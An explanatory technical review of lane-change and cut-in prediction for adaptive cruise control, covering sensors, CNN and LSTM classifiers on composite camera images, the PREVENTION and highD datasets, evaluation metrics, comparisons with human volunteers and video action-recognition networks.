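# Predicting lane changes and cut-ins with image classifiers and radar map forecasting

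## What is a cut-in, and what has to be predicted?

A cut-in is a lane change that puts another vehicle into the gap ahead of one's own car. Cut-ins are very common on busy motorways, and they expose a weakness of adaptive cruise control (ACC), the driver-assistance system that holds a chosen speed on an open road and a chosen distance behind slower traffic. ACC regulates its distance to one vehicle at a time, called the primary target. According to Lee, Kwon and colleagues in *Convolution Neural Network-based Lane Change Intention Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles for ACC*, commercial systems such as those of the Korean supplier Mando accept a merging car as the primary target only once it is fully inside the lane. Until then the system keeps following the old leader, which may be far ahead. When it switches to the merging car, the gap it is regulating suddenly shrinks and the car brakes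 late. Lee and colleagues write that most drivers press the brake pedal themselves in this situation, which cancels the ACC. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) criticises safety analyses that ignore the old leader's lingering influence as over-optimistic.

A car that can predict a cut-in could respond sooner. The ego vehicle is the car that carries the sensors, and the target vehicle is the one whose manoeuvre it tries to predict, but usage varies among researchers. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, reserves "cut-in" for an assertive move into a time gap of between 1.0 and 4.5 seconds, and "target vehicle" for the car that gets cut off.

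### One cut-in, moment by moment

Suppose a car in the right-hand lane is closing on a lorry and moves into the lane to its left, where the ego vehicle is approaching. In *Vehicle Lane Change Prediction on Highways*, Izquierdo, Quintanar and colleagues (2021) define three moments in a lane change. The start, f0, is when the turn signal comes on or sideways movement begins. The line crossing, f1, is when the middle of the car's rear is over the lane line. The end, f2, is when the sideways movement stops in the new lane.

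Recognising the manoeuvre after f0 is detection, because the evidence is already in view. Prediction means reporting the manoeuvre before f0, when the system can use only the circumstances: the lorry, the closing speed and the free space to the left.

People find it much harder to predict a lane change than to notice one that has already started. Izquierdo and colleagues showed 72 volunteers 30 clips each from a forward-facing car camera. A red box marked one vehicle, and the volunteers had to stop the clip as soon as they noticed a lane change coming. When any correct answer before the line crossing counted, they identified 86.7% of the left lane changes and 83.9% of the right ones. When the answer had to come before the lane change started, they identified 15.6% and 10.6%. Only four of the 72 volunteers answered before the start on average. Two features of the test made the task easier: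 two thirds of the clips contained a lane change, and the box showed people where to look.

*The PREVENTION Challenge* (Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2020), which appears to be an earlier analysis of the same trial, reports that people pressed the key an average of 1.20 seconds after the lane change started and 1.68 seconds before the line crossing. The same key presses can be described as more than a second late or more than a second and a half early, so a figure for anticipation is meaningful only if the reference moment is stated. Anticipation is usually measured from the announcement to the line crossing, f1.

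Together, the two averages give about 2.9 seconds between the start of a lane change and the crossing in these recordings. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues, 2025) counts back from the moment the vehicle's centre crosses the line, which it calls the most common definition. Using the rear instead would make little difference, since half a car length passes in under a tenth of a second at motorway speed. How far back the examples reach matters more. In some of the paper's set-ups, the networks learn from stretches of driving that end at most three seconds before the crossing. If the drivers in its German data take about as long as the Spanish ones, nearly all of those examples show a lane change already under way, and the task is mostly detection rather than prediction. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) counts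 back from the annotated start of the lane change instead, and reports about 89% accuracy for left and 87% for right lane changes three seconds before it. If the 2.9-second average applied there too, that would be almost six seconds before the crossing, a much more ambitious claim, although the roads and labels are different.

Designers must also choose whether to predict a lane change at a fixed instant or within an interval. De Cristofaro and colleagues warn that a network trained to spot lane changes exactly two seconds ahead, for example, may fail at slightly shorter or longer lead times. They instead predict whether a lane change will occur at any time within a set horizon. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) do the same in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, with horizons of one to six seconds. A long horizon allows an earlier warning, but *Evolutionary Physics-Informed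 Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) notes that the early cues are fainter, which makes the prediction less certain.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records brightness and colour. It shows lane markings, the outline of each vehicle and its turn signals, and it gives the direction of an object precisely. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from the image, and the error grows as the object gets further away.

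Radar sends out radio waves and measures a target's distance by timing the echo. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the target's radial speed, which is its speed along the line of sight. Radar also measures the target's angle, and it keeps working in darkness and bad weather. Sideways movement is harder to measure because a car sliding across the lane directly ahead has almost no radial speed from that movement. The system has to work out the movement from the car's positions in successive scans or from a top-view map that it builds from many targets.

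Lidar times pulses of laser light to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. The unit on the University of Alcalá's research car scans 32 layers ten times a second, with a distance error below 2 centimetres. Its nominal range is 100 metres, but the layers spread so far apart that it stops detecting ordinary cars at about 70 metres. The long-range radar in the car's front bumper reaches 200 metres. Few production cars have lidar. Radar and a camera are standard equipment for ACC, so Lee and colleagues used only one of each.

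### From measurements to a probability

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For lane changes, the classes are usually that the target vehicle keeps its lane, moves left or moves right. Most classifiers give each class a probability. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the output is 0.16 for lane keeping, 0.82 for a cut-in to the left and 0.02 for a cut-in to the right. The simplest rule is to choose the class with the highest probability. A more careful system acts only when the probability is above a threshold, or responds in proportion to it.

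That works only if the predicted probability is reliable. Kılınç and colleagues call a model well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 82 of every 100 manoeuvres predicted with a probability of 0.82 actually happen. A model can pick the right class most of the time and still be overconfident, which makes the downstream planning software brake too readily or not readily enough.

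A convolutional network (CNN) is a classifier suited to images. Its first layer holds small grids of numbers called filters. Each filter slides across the image, multiplies its numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so it responds strongly wherever the picture contains a certain pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant. Later layers treat those responses in the same way and pick up larger shapes. The last layer produces one score per class, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

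p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

with the same pattern for p₂ and p₃. Nobody sets the filters by hand. Training compares the network's output with the correct label for thousands of examples and adjusts every number a little each time to reduce the error.

An ordinary CNN looks at one picture and has no mechanism for a series of them, as Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications*, a review of the field. A lane change is a process in time. Either somebody packs the recent past into the picture, or a recurrent network takes over, which reads its input step by step and carries a memory along. The usual kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). At each step t it updates its memory s and its output h:

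sₜ = fₜ · sₜ₋₁ + iₜ · cₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(sₜ)

Here c is the new information. The factors f, i and o are gates with values between 0 and 1. The factor f sets how much of the old memory is kept, i sets how much of the new information is added, and o sets how much of the memory appears in the output. The network computes all of them from the current input and its previous output, using weights it learns in training. When f is close to 1, the memory can retain traces of a slow drift towards the lane line over many steps.

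### Counting right and wrong answers

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Precision for a given class is the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of actual cases of that class that the network finds, so it falls with each miss.

The counts below come from *Experimental validation of lane-change intention prediction methodologies based on CNN and LSTM*, in which Izquierdo, Quintanar and colleagues tested an early CNN on 7,380 images. Columns show what the vehicle was actually doing, and rows show the network's output.

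| Network's answer | No lane change | Left | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lane change | 2,452 | 888 | 935 | 57.4% |
| Left | 163 | 848 | 179 | 71.3% |
| Right | 145 | 124 | 1,646 | 86.0% |
| Recall | 88.8% | 45.6% | 59.6% | |

Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total, 4,946 out of 7,380, or 67.0%. The network was less accurate on left lane changes. It classified 888 of those 1,860 images as no lane change, more than it classified correctly.

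The table also makes the network look better than it would on a motorway, because the researchers had reduced the number of images without a lane change to balance the classes. Ignoring the direction of the lane change, the network flagged 61% of the lane-change images and 11% of the others, so 90% of its alarms were correct. But in the full recordings, only about 23,000 of more than 1.4 million detections show a vehicle in the middle of a lane change. At the same two rates, only about one flagged image in twelve would show a real lane change. (The rate of false alarms in quiet traffic may well be lower, since the test images all came from moments when some vehicle nearby was changing lane.) A usable system has to combine many images before it raises an alarm.

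Accuracy misleads in the other direction when one class dominates. In Song's data, the driver stays in lane in 78.5% of the samples, so a program that always answers "stay" scores 78.5% but finds no cut-ins. Song's most accurate model scored slightly lower, at 76.4%, with a cut-in precision of 51.0% and a recall of 24.0%. A second version raised recall to 49.0% but lowered precision to 42.0%. Which version is better depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A missed cut-in makes the car react late to a real danger, while a false alarm makes it brake unnecessarily, perhaps with another vehicle close behind.

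### The view from the car and the view from above

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets. One is PREVENTION, described in *The PREVENTION dataset* (2019). Izquierdo, Quintanar and colleagues recorded 356 minutes and 540 kilometres of driving from a car fitted with cameras, lidar and radar, mostly on motorways around Madrid. They labelled more than 900 lane changes by hand, which lasted 3.76 seconds on average, and marked those that were cut-ins into the ego vehicle's lane.

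The main strength of PREVENTION is that its data include problems an on-board system will face, such as lorries hiding cars and distant vehicles covering only a few pixels. Turn signals are also visible, which matters because about one driver in six never signalled in the 615 lane changes that Quintanar and colleagues used. However, the dataset is small, with three people driving on five days around midday. Later studies also dropped lane changes that were far away or hard to make out, which left 714 for the early CNN and made the test easier than real driving.

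Krajewski, Bock and colleagues filmed motorway traffic from a drone for *The highD Dataset* (2018). They recorded 16.5 hours at six sites near Cologne, covering about 420 metres of road at a time. Software extracted the tracks of 110,000 vehicles, with a mean position error below 3 centimetres. The tracks include 5,600 complete lane changes, of which 850 were cut-ins from the right. Vehicles don't hide one another because the camera looks down from above. Drivers hardly notice a drone, whereas a car with a lidar on its roof may change the behaviour of those around it, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) also notes.

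highD is the better source for studying how drivers behave before a lane change, but it is much less useful for judging whether a car's sensors could have observed that behaviour. A model trained on highD may be given the position and speed of all eight neighbours of the target vehicle, including a leader that the ego vehicle's sensors would never detect. Kılınç and colleagues address this by deleting observations at random. This is a sensible first step, but real gaps are not random, because a lorry can hide the same car for many seconds, and that car may be the reason for the coming lane change.

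The drone also records each vehicle only briefly, for a median of 13.6 seconds, which limits research on early prediction. De Cristofaro and colleagues could use 9,517 lane changes with one second of observation and a three-second horizon, but only 3,835 with three seconds of observation and a six-second horizon. The common speeds in highD are around 80 km/h for lorries and 120 km/h for cars, but according to a figure Lee and colleagues cite, nearly 74% of crashes of this kind happen on roads with speeds of 45 mph (72 km/h) or less. Both collections were recorded in daytime, and Krajewski and colleagues flew only in sunshine and calm air. Neither can be used to test how a predictor performs at night or in heavy rain.

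### A label or a forecast of positions

Some prediction systems output a label for the driver's intention, such as "left lane change within three seconds", with a probability. Labels take little computation and are easy to check against a human annotator's, but they are coarse. Mozaffari and colleagues observe that a sharp lane change and a gentle one get the same label, and that a set of classes made for motorways is no use at a junction. A label also doesn't specify where the other car will be in two seconds, which the ego vehicle needs to estimate to decide how hard to brake.

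The other kind forecasts positions, for example as a trajectory, which is a series of future locations for one vehicle. A single predicted trajectory can be badly wrong. Mozaffari and colleagues give the example of a driver closing on a slower car, who may either brake or change lane. A network trained to minimise its average error may predict a path between those two outcomes, which runs into the car in front.

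A forecast can also take the form of an occupancy grid, a map of the road from above in which each cell holds the probability that something will be there at a given future time. The grid can show both possibilities at once, with one patch of likely cells behind the slow car and another in the next lane. The size of the cells limits its precision, and smaller cells require more computation. The grid also doesn't label manoeuvres, so it needs a further rule for when the probability in the ego vehicle's own lane is high enough to count as a cut-in. Its misses, false alarms and anticipation can't be compared with a classifier's without that rule.

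## How does an image classifier recognise a coming lane change?

An ordinary camera image is hard for a lane-change classifier to use. It usually contains several vehicles, and one may be changing lane while the others stay in theirs, so the image would need several labels. It also doesn't show movement, so a car drifting towards the lane line can look just like one whose driver keeps slightly to one side. The University of Alcalá group dealt with both problems by redrawing the image once for every vehicle in it.

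### A separate picture for each vehicle

A colour picture consists of a red, a green and a blue layer, each holding a brightness from 0 to 255 for every pixel. Izquierdo and colleagues turn the camera picture grey, so that it fits in the red layer alone but still shows the lane markings and the layout of the road. They draw the target vehicle's current and earlier outlines in the blue layer, and those of all the other vehicles in the green layer. A scene with three cars therefore produces three composite pictures, which have the same red layer but a different car in the blue layer.

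The group draws older outlines fainter. In its 2019 version, the current outline has a brightness of 200, and each of up to ten earlier outlines is 10 steps darker than the one after it. The outlines of a car that holds its position relative to the camera almost overlap, while those of a car that moves sideways form a trail. One layer has room for 255 distinct outlines, and the picture stays the same size regardless of the length of the trail or the number of vehicles. Feeding the network a stack of whole camera pictures instead would add a full picture's worth of data for every extra moment, and the group judged this unworkable on its hardware.

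Filled shapes would mark a vehicle more boldly than outlines, but they would often hide its trail. When a vehicle gets closer, its image grows, and each new filled shape covers the smaller, older ones. An outline covers only the pixels along its edge, so the older outlines stay visible inside it.

Lee and colleagues had already given a CNN a simplified black-and-white view from above, which Izquierdo and colleagues criticise for leaving out vehicles' appearance, including turn signals. The composite keeps the camera picture, so it can include these details. But it needs accurate outlines, which come from Mask R-CNN, a network that finds each object in a picture and marks the pixels belonging to it. This takes 65 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 2080 Ti, a powerful desktop graphics card, and drawing each vehicle's composite takes another 1.24 milliseconds. With ten vehicles in view, about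 77 of the 100 milliseconds between camera frames have passed before the classifier starts.

The trail also depends on matching each outline with the right vehicle in the previous frame. The software matches them by overlap, which it calculates by dividing the area two outlines share by the area of the smaller one. In the 2019 work, this method sometimes matched an oncoming car with a car in the fast lane, and the researchers corrected the faulty tracks by hand, which would not be possible for a system on the road.

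### Two designs from 2019

Izquierdo and colleagues first designed their own network and trained it from scratch on the composite images. They reasoned that existing networks, trained on ordinary photographs, would be a poor starting point for such artificial images. Their network had five convolutional layers and took each image at its full size of 1,920 by 600 pixels. Training on 22,140 images took almost 28 hours, and the network reached an accuracy of 67.0%.

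The rival design did without the composite. It cut a square around the target vehicle out of the ten most recent frames and passed each crop through GoogLeNet, a network that had already learned to classify everyday photographs. The researchers ignored GoogLeNet's own answer and kept the 1,024 numbers it computes shortly before it, which serve as a compact description of the crop. An LSTM then read the ten descriptions in order and produced the class. Training took about four minutes, and accuracy reached about 74%, depending on how large the crop was:

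| Size of the crop | Accuracy | Accuracy with the vehicle's position and size added |
|---|---|---|
| Always 600 pixels | 59.7% | 57.2% |
| As large as the vehicle | 73.6% | 74.5% |
| Twice as large as the vehicle | 74.4% | 74.5% |

The large crop probably did badly because it often contains neighbouring cars and little in it shows which one is the target. The road around the vehicle contributed surprisingly little, as a crop that removed nearly all of it did almost as well as one twice the size. Adding the vehicle's position in the picture, which could have helped the LSTM detect sideways movement, improved the result by less than a percentage point. Most of the usable evidence seems to have come from the vehicle's appearance, such as the angle of its body.

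Izquierdo and colleagues suggested that their own network did worse because they had too few images to train it from scratch, because they had chosen its layers badly, or because GoogLeNet had better features. Their experiment couldn't show which of these explanations were correct. In their next study, they dropped their objection to ready-made networks and combined them with the composite.

### Training a standard network

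In their 2021 study, Izquierdo and colleagues compared six published networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, GoogLeNet, and ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its result to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. All six networks had already been trained on photographs. The researchers replaced the last layer of each with one that produces three scores, for keeping the lane, changing left and changing right. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

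These networks accept pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so the software first shrinks the composite. The width shrinks by a factor of 8.6 and the height by only 2.7. A distant car 60 pixels wide becomes 7 pixels wide, and its turn signal may disappear. The picture loses more detail horizontally than vertically, and sideways movement is the main sign of a lane change.

Every image from the start of a lane change to the line crossing gets the label "left" or "right". Izquierdo Gonzalo (2020), in *Prediction of Vehicle Intentions for Advanced Autonomous Driving*, the doctoral thesis behind the paper, gives the numbers: 17,473 images of left changes, 25,420 of right changes and 148,523 of vehicles that kept their lane while somebody nearby was changing. A network could get 78% of these right by always answering "keeps its lane". To discourage that, the researchers weighted the error that training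 tries to reduce:

loss = −w · ln(p)

Here p is the probability the network assigned to the correct class, and w is a weight inversely proportional to the number of images in that class. With these counts, the weights are about 0.07 for lane keeping, 0.55 for left changes and 0.38 for right changes. One bad prediction on a left change therefore adds as much to the loss as eight or nine equally bad predictions on lane keeping.

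In the main 2021 test, each network was trained on ten of the eleven PREVENTION recordings and tested on the remaining one, until every recording had served as the test. ResNet50 did best on single images, with 86.9% correct. This is not directly comparable with the 67% and 74% of 2019, because the 2019 test had similar numbers of images in each class, whereas more than three quarters of the 2021 images showed lane keeping. Averaging the recall of the three classes removes most of the difference. The 2019 network then scores 65%, GoogLeNet with the LSTM 73%, and ResNet50 also 73%, with 93% for lane keeping, 58% for left changes and 69% for right ones. Some tables in the thesis swap precision and recall, but the counts in its appendix show which is which. The composite with a ready-made network did clearly better than the composite with a home-made one, but not clearly better than the crops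 and the LSTM. The 2021 test was stricter, however, because it used whole recordings that the network had not been trained on.

The classifier described so far only detects lane changes, because its labels start when the lane change does. To make it predict them, the researchers started the "left" and "right" labels ten frames earlier, or about one second. They went no further because the labels become arbitrary: with a long enough horizon, nearly every vehicle counts as about to change lane. Izquierdo Gonzalo gives the example of a car overtaking a lorry on an otherwise empty road. The car will almost certainly return to the right-hand lane, so "right" is a sensible answer, but whether it counts as correct depends only on how long before the lane change the label starts.

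### From single images to a manoeuvre

A network that classifies each frame separately may output "left", "keeps its lane" and "left" within three tenths of a second. Izquierdo Gonzalo smooths these outputs with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The states are the same three classes, and the probabilities of moving between them come from counts in the recordings. For instance, the recordings had 413 left changes among 876,384 lane-keeping images, so the chance that a vehicle starts a left change in a given frame is 413 / 876,384, or about 0.0005.

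| From one frame to the next | Keeps its lane | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 0.9990 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Left | 0.0236 | 0.9764 | 0 |
| Right | 0.0169 | 0 | 0.9831 |

The zeros mean that a vehicle can't go from a left change straight into a right one. At each frame the chain first works out what to expect before looking at the new image:

expected(j) = Σᵢ T(i, j) · previous(i)

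T(i, j) is the entry in row i and column j of the table. The system then combines this expectation with the network's output for the new image. The simplest way is to multiply the two for each class and rescale the results so they add up to one.

Suppose a vehicle has certainly been keeping its lane, and the network now gives 0.82 for left, 0.16 for lane keeping and 0.02 for right in every frame. Under that rule, the combined probability of a left change is only 0.2% after one frame, so a single stray output has almost no effect. The probability then rises to 1.4%, 7%, 27% and 65% over the next four frames, so "left" becomes the most likely class after five frames, or half a second.

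The chain also corrects for a side effect of the class weights. Weighting trains the network as if the three classes were equally common, so its raw output overstates the probability of a lane change. The transition probabilities account for how rare lane changes are. However, the calculation doesn't account for the similarity between successive frames. Two composites a tenth of a second apart share most of their outlines, so a network that misclassifies one will probably misclassify the next. The chain counts each repetition as new evidence, so in the example above five repeated errors would be enough for a false alarm. Kılınç and colleagues still use a recursive filter of this general type in 2026, but they apply it to measured speeds and distances instead of images.

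### What people could do with the same recordings

Izquierdo and colleagues compared the networks with their 72 volunteers, who watched 2,160 clips in all, a third from each class. The researchers picked lane-keeping clips that resembled the others, with cars following or overtaking, so that the traffic situation alone would not reveal the answer. Each lane change came after a random five to ten seconds of ordinary driving. The researchers counted a lane change as correct if the volunteer gave the right direction before the car crossed the line, and a lane-keeping clip as correct if the volunteer let it run to the end.

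Under that rule, people classified 83.9% of the clips correctly and reacted on average 1.08 seconds after the lane change began, or 1.66 seconds before the car crossed the line. They foresaw 15.6% of left changes and 10.6% of right ones, but even these figures may overstate their ability to predict. In the lane-keeping clips, they wrongly announced a left change 10.1% of the time and a right change 8.8% of the time. The clips differ in length, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but some of the apparent foresight was probably guesswork. Quintanar and colleagues found that people tended to press the key when a car moved slightly within its lane.

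Predicting a lane change before it starts is harder because the start is defined as the moment the turn signal comes on, if that happens before the car moves sideways. In one example in the thesis, the signal came on 24 frames, or 2.4 seconds, before the movement. A volunteer who responded promptly to that signal would still have counted as late, even with more than two seconds left before the car moved sideways.

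### The networks beside the people

The table gives the results for whole manoeuvres, with the Markov chain applied. A lane change counted as correct only if the network predicted the right direction before the vehicle crossed the line, and a lane-keeping stretch only if none of its images triggered an alarm. The overall accuracy gives lane changes about two thirds of the weight, as in the human test.

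| | Anticipation | Lane changes correct | Lane keeping correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.66 s | 85.3% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| *Trained to detect* | | | | |
| SqueezeNet | 2.43 s | 90.9% | 66.6% | 82.9% |
| ResNet50 | 2.09 s | 87.3% | 84.5% | 86.4% |
| ResNet101 | 2.28 s | 79.7% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| *Trained to predict* | | | | |
| SqueezeNet | 3.11 s | 90.7% | 67.0% | 82.8% |
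| ResNet50 | 2.58 s | 82.2% | 84.5% | 83.0% |
| ResNet101 | 2.69 s | 83.5% | 83.3% | 83.4% |

In detection, ResNet50 was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the volunteers and 0.43 seconds earlier. The group later ran this version on its own car on a test track. ResNet101, trained to predict, was about as accurate as the volunteers and 1.03 seconds earlier. It predicted 49.5% of the lane changes before they began, by an average of 0.72 seconds, while the volunteers predicted 13%. Its false alarm rate on lane-keeping vehicles was 16.7%, compared with 18.9% for the volunteers. These results are better evidence of prediction than the headline accuracies, which give full credit for an answer just before the vehicle crosses the line. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, criticises that rule because the lane change is nearly half complete by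 then, which makes the task closer to late recognition than to early warning.

ResNet50's lead in accuracy is less secure than its lead in time. The thesis also reports results for two other ways of dividing the recordings into training and test data. ResNet50 scored 77.1% when trained on half of each recording, and 82.7% when trained on some whole recordings and tested on others. Both scores are below the volunteers'. Those divisions left less training data, which may explain the drop. But ResNet50 was also the best of six networks on the same test the researchers used to compare them, and choosing a winner that way tends to overstate how good it is. ResNet101's prediction accuracy varied less, between 81.4% and 84.7%, and its anticipation never fell below 2.5 seconds.

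The test is weak evidence of how well a classifier would work on roads elsewhere, because the eleven recordings cover overlapping stretches of the same motorways around Madrid. In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) trained a network on vehicle positions from German and Hong Kong motorways. Accuracy was 85.44% when training and test data came from the same place and 71.94% when they did not. Training on both together raised accuracy to as much as 86.84%. The drop may be a different size for a camera system, because this network used vehicle tracks instead of images, but a camera system would also have to adapt to things like unfamiliar road markings and light. The survey found that PREVENTION was still the only benchmark in use for predicting lane changes from video in 2025.

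### Early or right

SqueezeNet gave the earliest warnings, 3.11 seconds before the line crossing, and predicted 70.2% of lane changes before they began. It also raised a false alarm for one in three vehicles that stayed in their lane. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the other simple networks, performed similarly.

In the single-image tests, SqueezeNet, trained to detect, recognised 74% of the left-change images and 76% of the right-change ones, compared with 58% and 69% for ResNet50. But only 41% of its "left" classifications and 51% of its "right" ones were correct, compared with 65% and 74% for ResNet50. Izquierdo Gonzalo suggests that the simple networks react more readily to small variations. A slight drift towards the line is often the first visible sign of a lane change, but drivers also drift all the time without changing lanes. A system that treats drift as sufficient evidence will therefore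 recognise lane changes early but often report ones that don't happen.

The overall accuracy obscures the false alarms, because two thirds of it comes from lane changes. The accuracy figures imply that only about one in nine manoeuvres in the thesis's full test set was a lane change. At that proportion, 900 manoeuvres would include 100 lane changes and 800 other manoeuvres. Using the rates in the table, SqueezeNet in its detection version would recognise 91 of the lane changes and raise 267 false alarms, while ResNet50 would recognise 87 and raise 124. SqueezeNet would therefore recognise four more lane changes but raise 143 more false alarms. That is a poor trade-off if every alarm makes the car brake, but it might be acceptable if the system only eases off the accelerator slightly.

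People show a similar pattern. Among the 72 volunteers, accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower for each second earlier that a person reacted. This compares hasty people with cautious ones, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy one person would lose by pressing sooner.

The trade-off between anticipation and accuracy isn't fixed for machines either. Moving the training labels one second earlier brought SqueezeNet's announcements forward by 0.68 seconds and left its accuracy almost unchanged. The same change brought ResNet50's announcements forward by 0.49 seconds but lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points. A designer can also raise the probability required for an alarm, which delays announcements but removes some false alarms. The table shows each trained network at only one setting, so it can't be used to tell whether SqueezeNet with a higher threshold would match ResNet50 or still do worse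 at the same anticipation.

### Was it a fair contest?

In some ways the human test was easier than driving. A red box showed participants which vehicle to watch, so Izquierdo and colleagues expect drivers to react more slowly on the road. The researchers had also removed clips that seemed unclear, such as those where the vehicle was too far away.

In other ways the comparison put people at a disadvantage. They watched cropped video from one forward-facing camera at ten frames a second, without mirrors or any feeling of their own car's speed. They got their results only after the last clip, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes during the test, whereas the networks had learned from thousands of labelled images of the same motorways. People could also spoil a lane-change clip with a wrong press at any time in the five to ten seconds before the manoeuvre, while the networks' score for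 a lane change covered at most one second before the start.

The volunteers' times also include the delay in pressing a key after seeing something, which is around a fifth of a second. The networks' times start at the camera frame but leave out the 65 milliseconds for the outlines and the time for everything after that. Allowing for both would cut ResNet50's lead from 0.43 seconds to roughly 0.15. The key-press delay belongs in a comparison of who would respond first, since a driver also needs time to reach the brake, but not in a comparison of who recognised the lane change sooner. ResNet101, which led by a full second, stays ahead with or without these adjustments.

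The group recruited its volunteers from students, staff, friends and relatives around its own engineering school. According to Quintanar and colleagues, their average age was 24 and 21% had no driving licence. People without a licence had the worst results, and those with more than two years' experience had the best. A sample of experienced motorway drivers would probably have scored above 83.9%, which could easily have erased the system's 2.5-point advantage. The figures support the claim that a camera and a CNN can match a casual observer's accuracy and give an earlier warning, but they are weak evidence that the system is better than a good driver.

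### Scenes that misled the network

Izquierdo Gonzalo also describes individual scenes, using the prediction version of ResNet101. In one, a car overtakes the ego vehicle and cuts in ahead of it, and the system predicts this 3.1 seconds before the car crosses the line. A second car is on an entry ramp that is about to end. Any driver would expect it to merge, but the system predicted this only 1.2 seconds before the crossing, when the ramp was already running out. Meanwhile, the system wrongly predicted a right lane change for a third car, which had some free space beside it because of the ramp.

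Another car was leaving the motorway with its turn signal on, and the system missed it. The thesis suggests that the car had shown too little movement and that other vehicles were hiding the exit. Shrinking the picture may also have contributed. One argument for using camera pictures was that they can include turn signals, but the signal did not help here.

In the most worrying case, a driver forced their way into a gap that was physically long enough but far too short by law or normal habit. The system predicted the manoeuvre 0.1 seconds before the line crossing. Izquierdo Gonzalo takes this as a sign that the network uses the free space available to estimate which manoeuvres are realistic. That may be right, and it would explain many of the correct predictions. It would also mean that the warning comes latest for the cut-ins that leave the ego vehicle least room, because a network that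 learns from typical driving has few examples of reckless manoeuvres.

The last scene exposes a weakness in the composite. The system correctly predicted a left lane change 3.8 seconds ahead. The ego vehicle also began to steer left 0.6 seconds later, which shifted the whole view to the right and made the manoeuvre look like a right lane change. The system then dropped its correct prediction and returned to "left" only when the ego vehicle had stopped turning and the other car had reached the line. The trail records a vehicle's position in the picture, not on the road, so any turn by the ego vehicle bends the trails of all the others.

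## What do video and trajectory models add to single-image classifiers?

The composite picture reduces a vehicle's recent movement to a trail of outlines, and the trail bends whenever the ego vehicle steers. A network can instead take a video clip of the target vehicle, a few numbers describing the vehicle's bounding box in the picture, or the measured positions and speeds of the vehicle and its neighbours.

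### Clips of the target vehicle

Computer-vision researchers have built many networks that recognise human actions, such as a tennis serve, in short videos. *Two-Stream Networks for Lane-Change Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles* (Fernández-Llorca, Biparva and colleagues, 2020) treated a lane change as another action to recognise and trained two of these networks on PREVENTION. *Video action recognition for lane-change classification and prediction of surrounding vehicles* (Biparva, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2021) added two more networks.

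The software crops a square centred on the target vehicle from each frame and resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels. When the ego vehicle steers, the target and its surroundings shift together in the picture, so centring the crop should remove much of the distortion that bent the trails.

A two-stream network consists of two CNNs. One learns from the appearance of the crops, and the other learns from the optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. Because the vehicle stays in the middle of each crop, the flow mostly shows how the lane markings and other cars move relative to it. Each CNN produces its own class probabilities, and the network combines them only at the end.

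That late combination is a weakness when neither stream has enough evidence alone. A car with its turn signal on may still be staying in its lane, for example. The spatiotemporal multiplier network connects the streams earlier. In simplified form, each block computes:

new appearance = old appearance + F(old appearance × motion)

F stands for learned layers, and the multiplication is element by element, so the motion features can strengthen or suppress each appearance feature. The inflated 3D network instead extends its filters through time, so one filter covers several frames. SlowFast needs no optical flow. Its slow path takes a few frames and learns appearance, while its fast path takes eight times as many frames but has only an eighth as many channels.

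The table shows the accuracy of each network on two-second clips that end one or two seconds before the line crossing. The tight crop just fits the vehicle, and the wide crop is four times as large.

| Network | 1 s before, tight | 1 s before, wide | 2 s before, tight | 2 s before, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 82.6% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Two-stream | 84.1% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 90.9% |
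| Multiplier | 84.7% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 91.9% |
| Inflated 3D | 81.3% | 83.6% | 81.0% | 83.6% |
| SlowFast | 85.2% | 88.0% | – | – |

(SlowFast ran short of graphics memory in the two-second test, and the researchers call its results there inconclusive. Its best one-second score was 88.96%, with a crop twice the size of the vehicle.)

Surroundings mattered more here than in the 2019 test with GoogLeNet and an LSTM, where a larger crop added less than a percentage point. A tight crop leaves little road for calculating optical flow and cuts out any slow lorry ahead or free space alongside. But in the wide crop, the vehicle is only about 28 pixels across, so a turn signal may be too small to see.

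The accuracies are less impressive given the class counts. In the two-second test, 495 of the 608 validation clips contained no lane change, so a program that always answered "no lane change" would have scored 81.4%. The inflated 3D network scored barely higher than that, and the multiplier network clearly higher. The multiplier network gave the right direction for 83 of the 113 lane changes, gave the wrong direction for 19 and missed 11. It also raised 19 false alarms. Its recall averaged over the three classes was 81%, compared with 73% for ResNet50 on single composite images. Some of that gain may come from an easier test, since Biparva and colleagues set aside 15% of the samples and don't mention keeping all samples from one recording on the same side of the split.

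The multiplier network did better two seconds before the crossing than one second before it, and better than on clips of the same length that ran right up to the crossing (86.2%). It is hard to believe that lane changes are easier to predict earlier, since a later clip shows more of the manoeuvre. Biparva and colleagues suggest that a harder task made the network generalise better, but the selection of clips is at least as likely an explanation.

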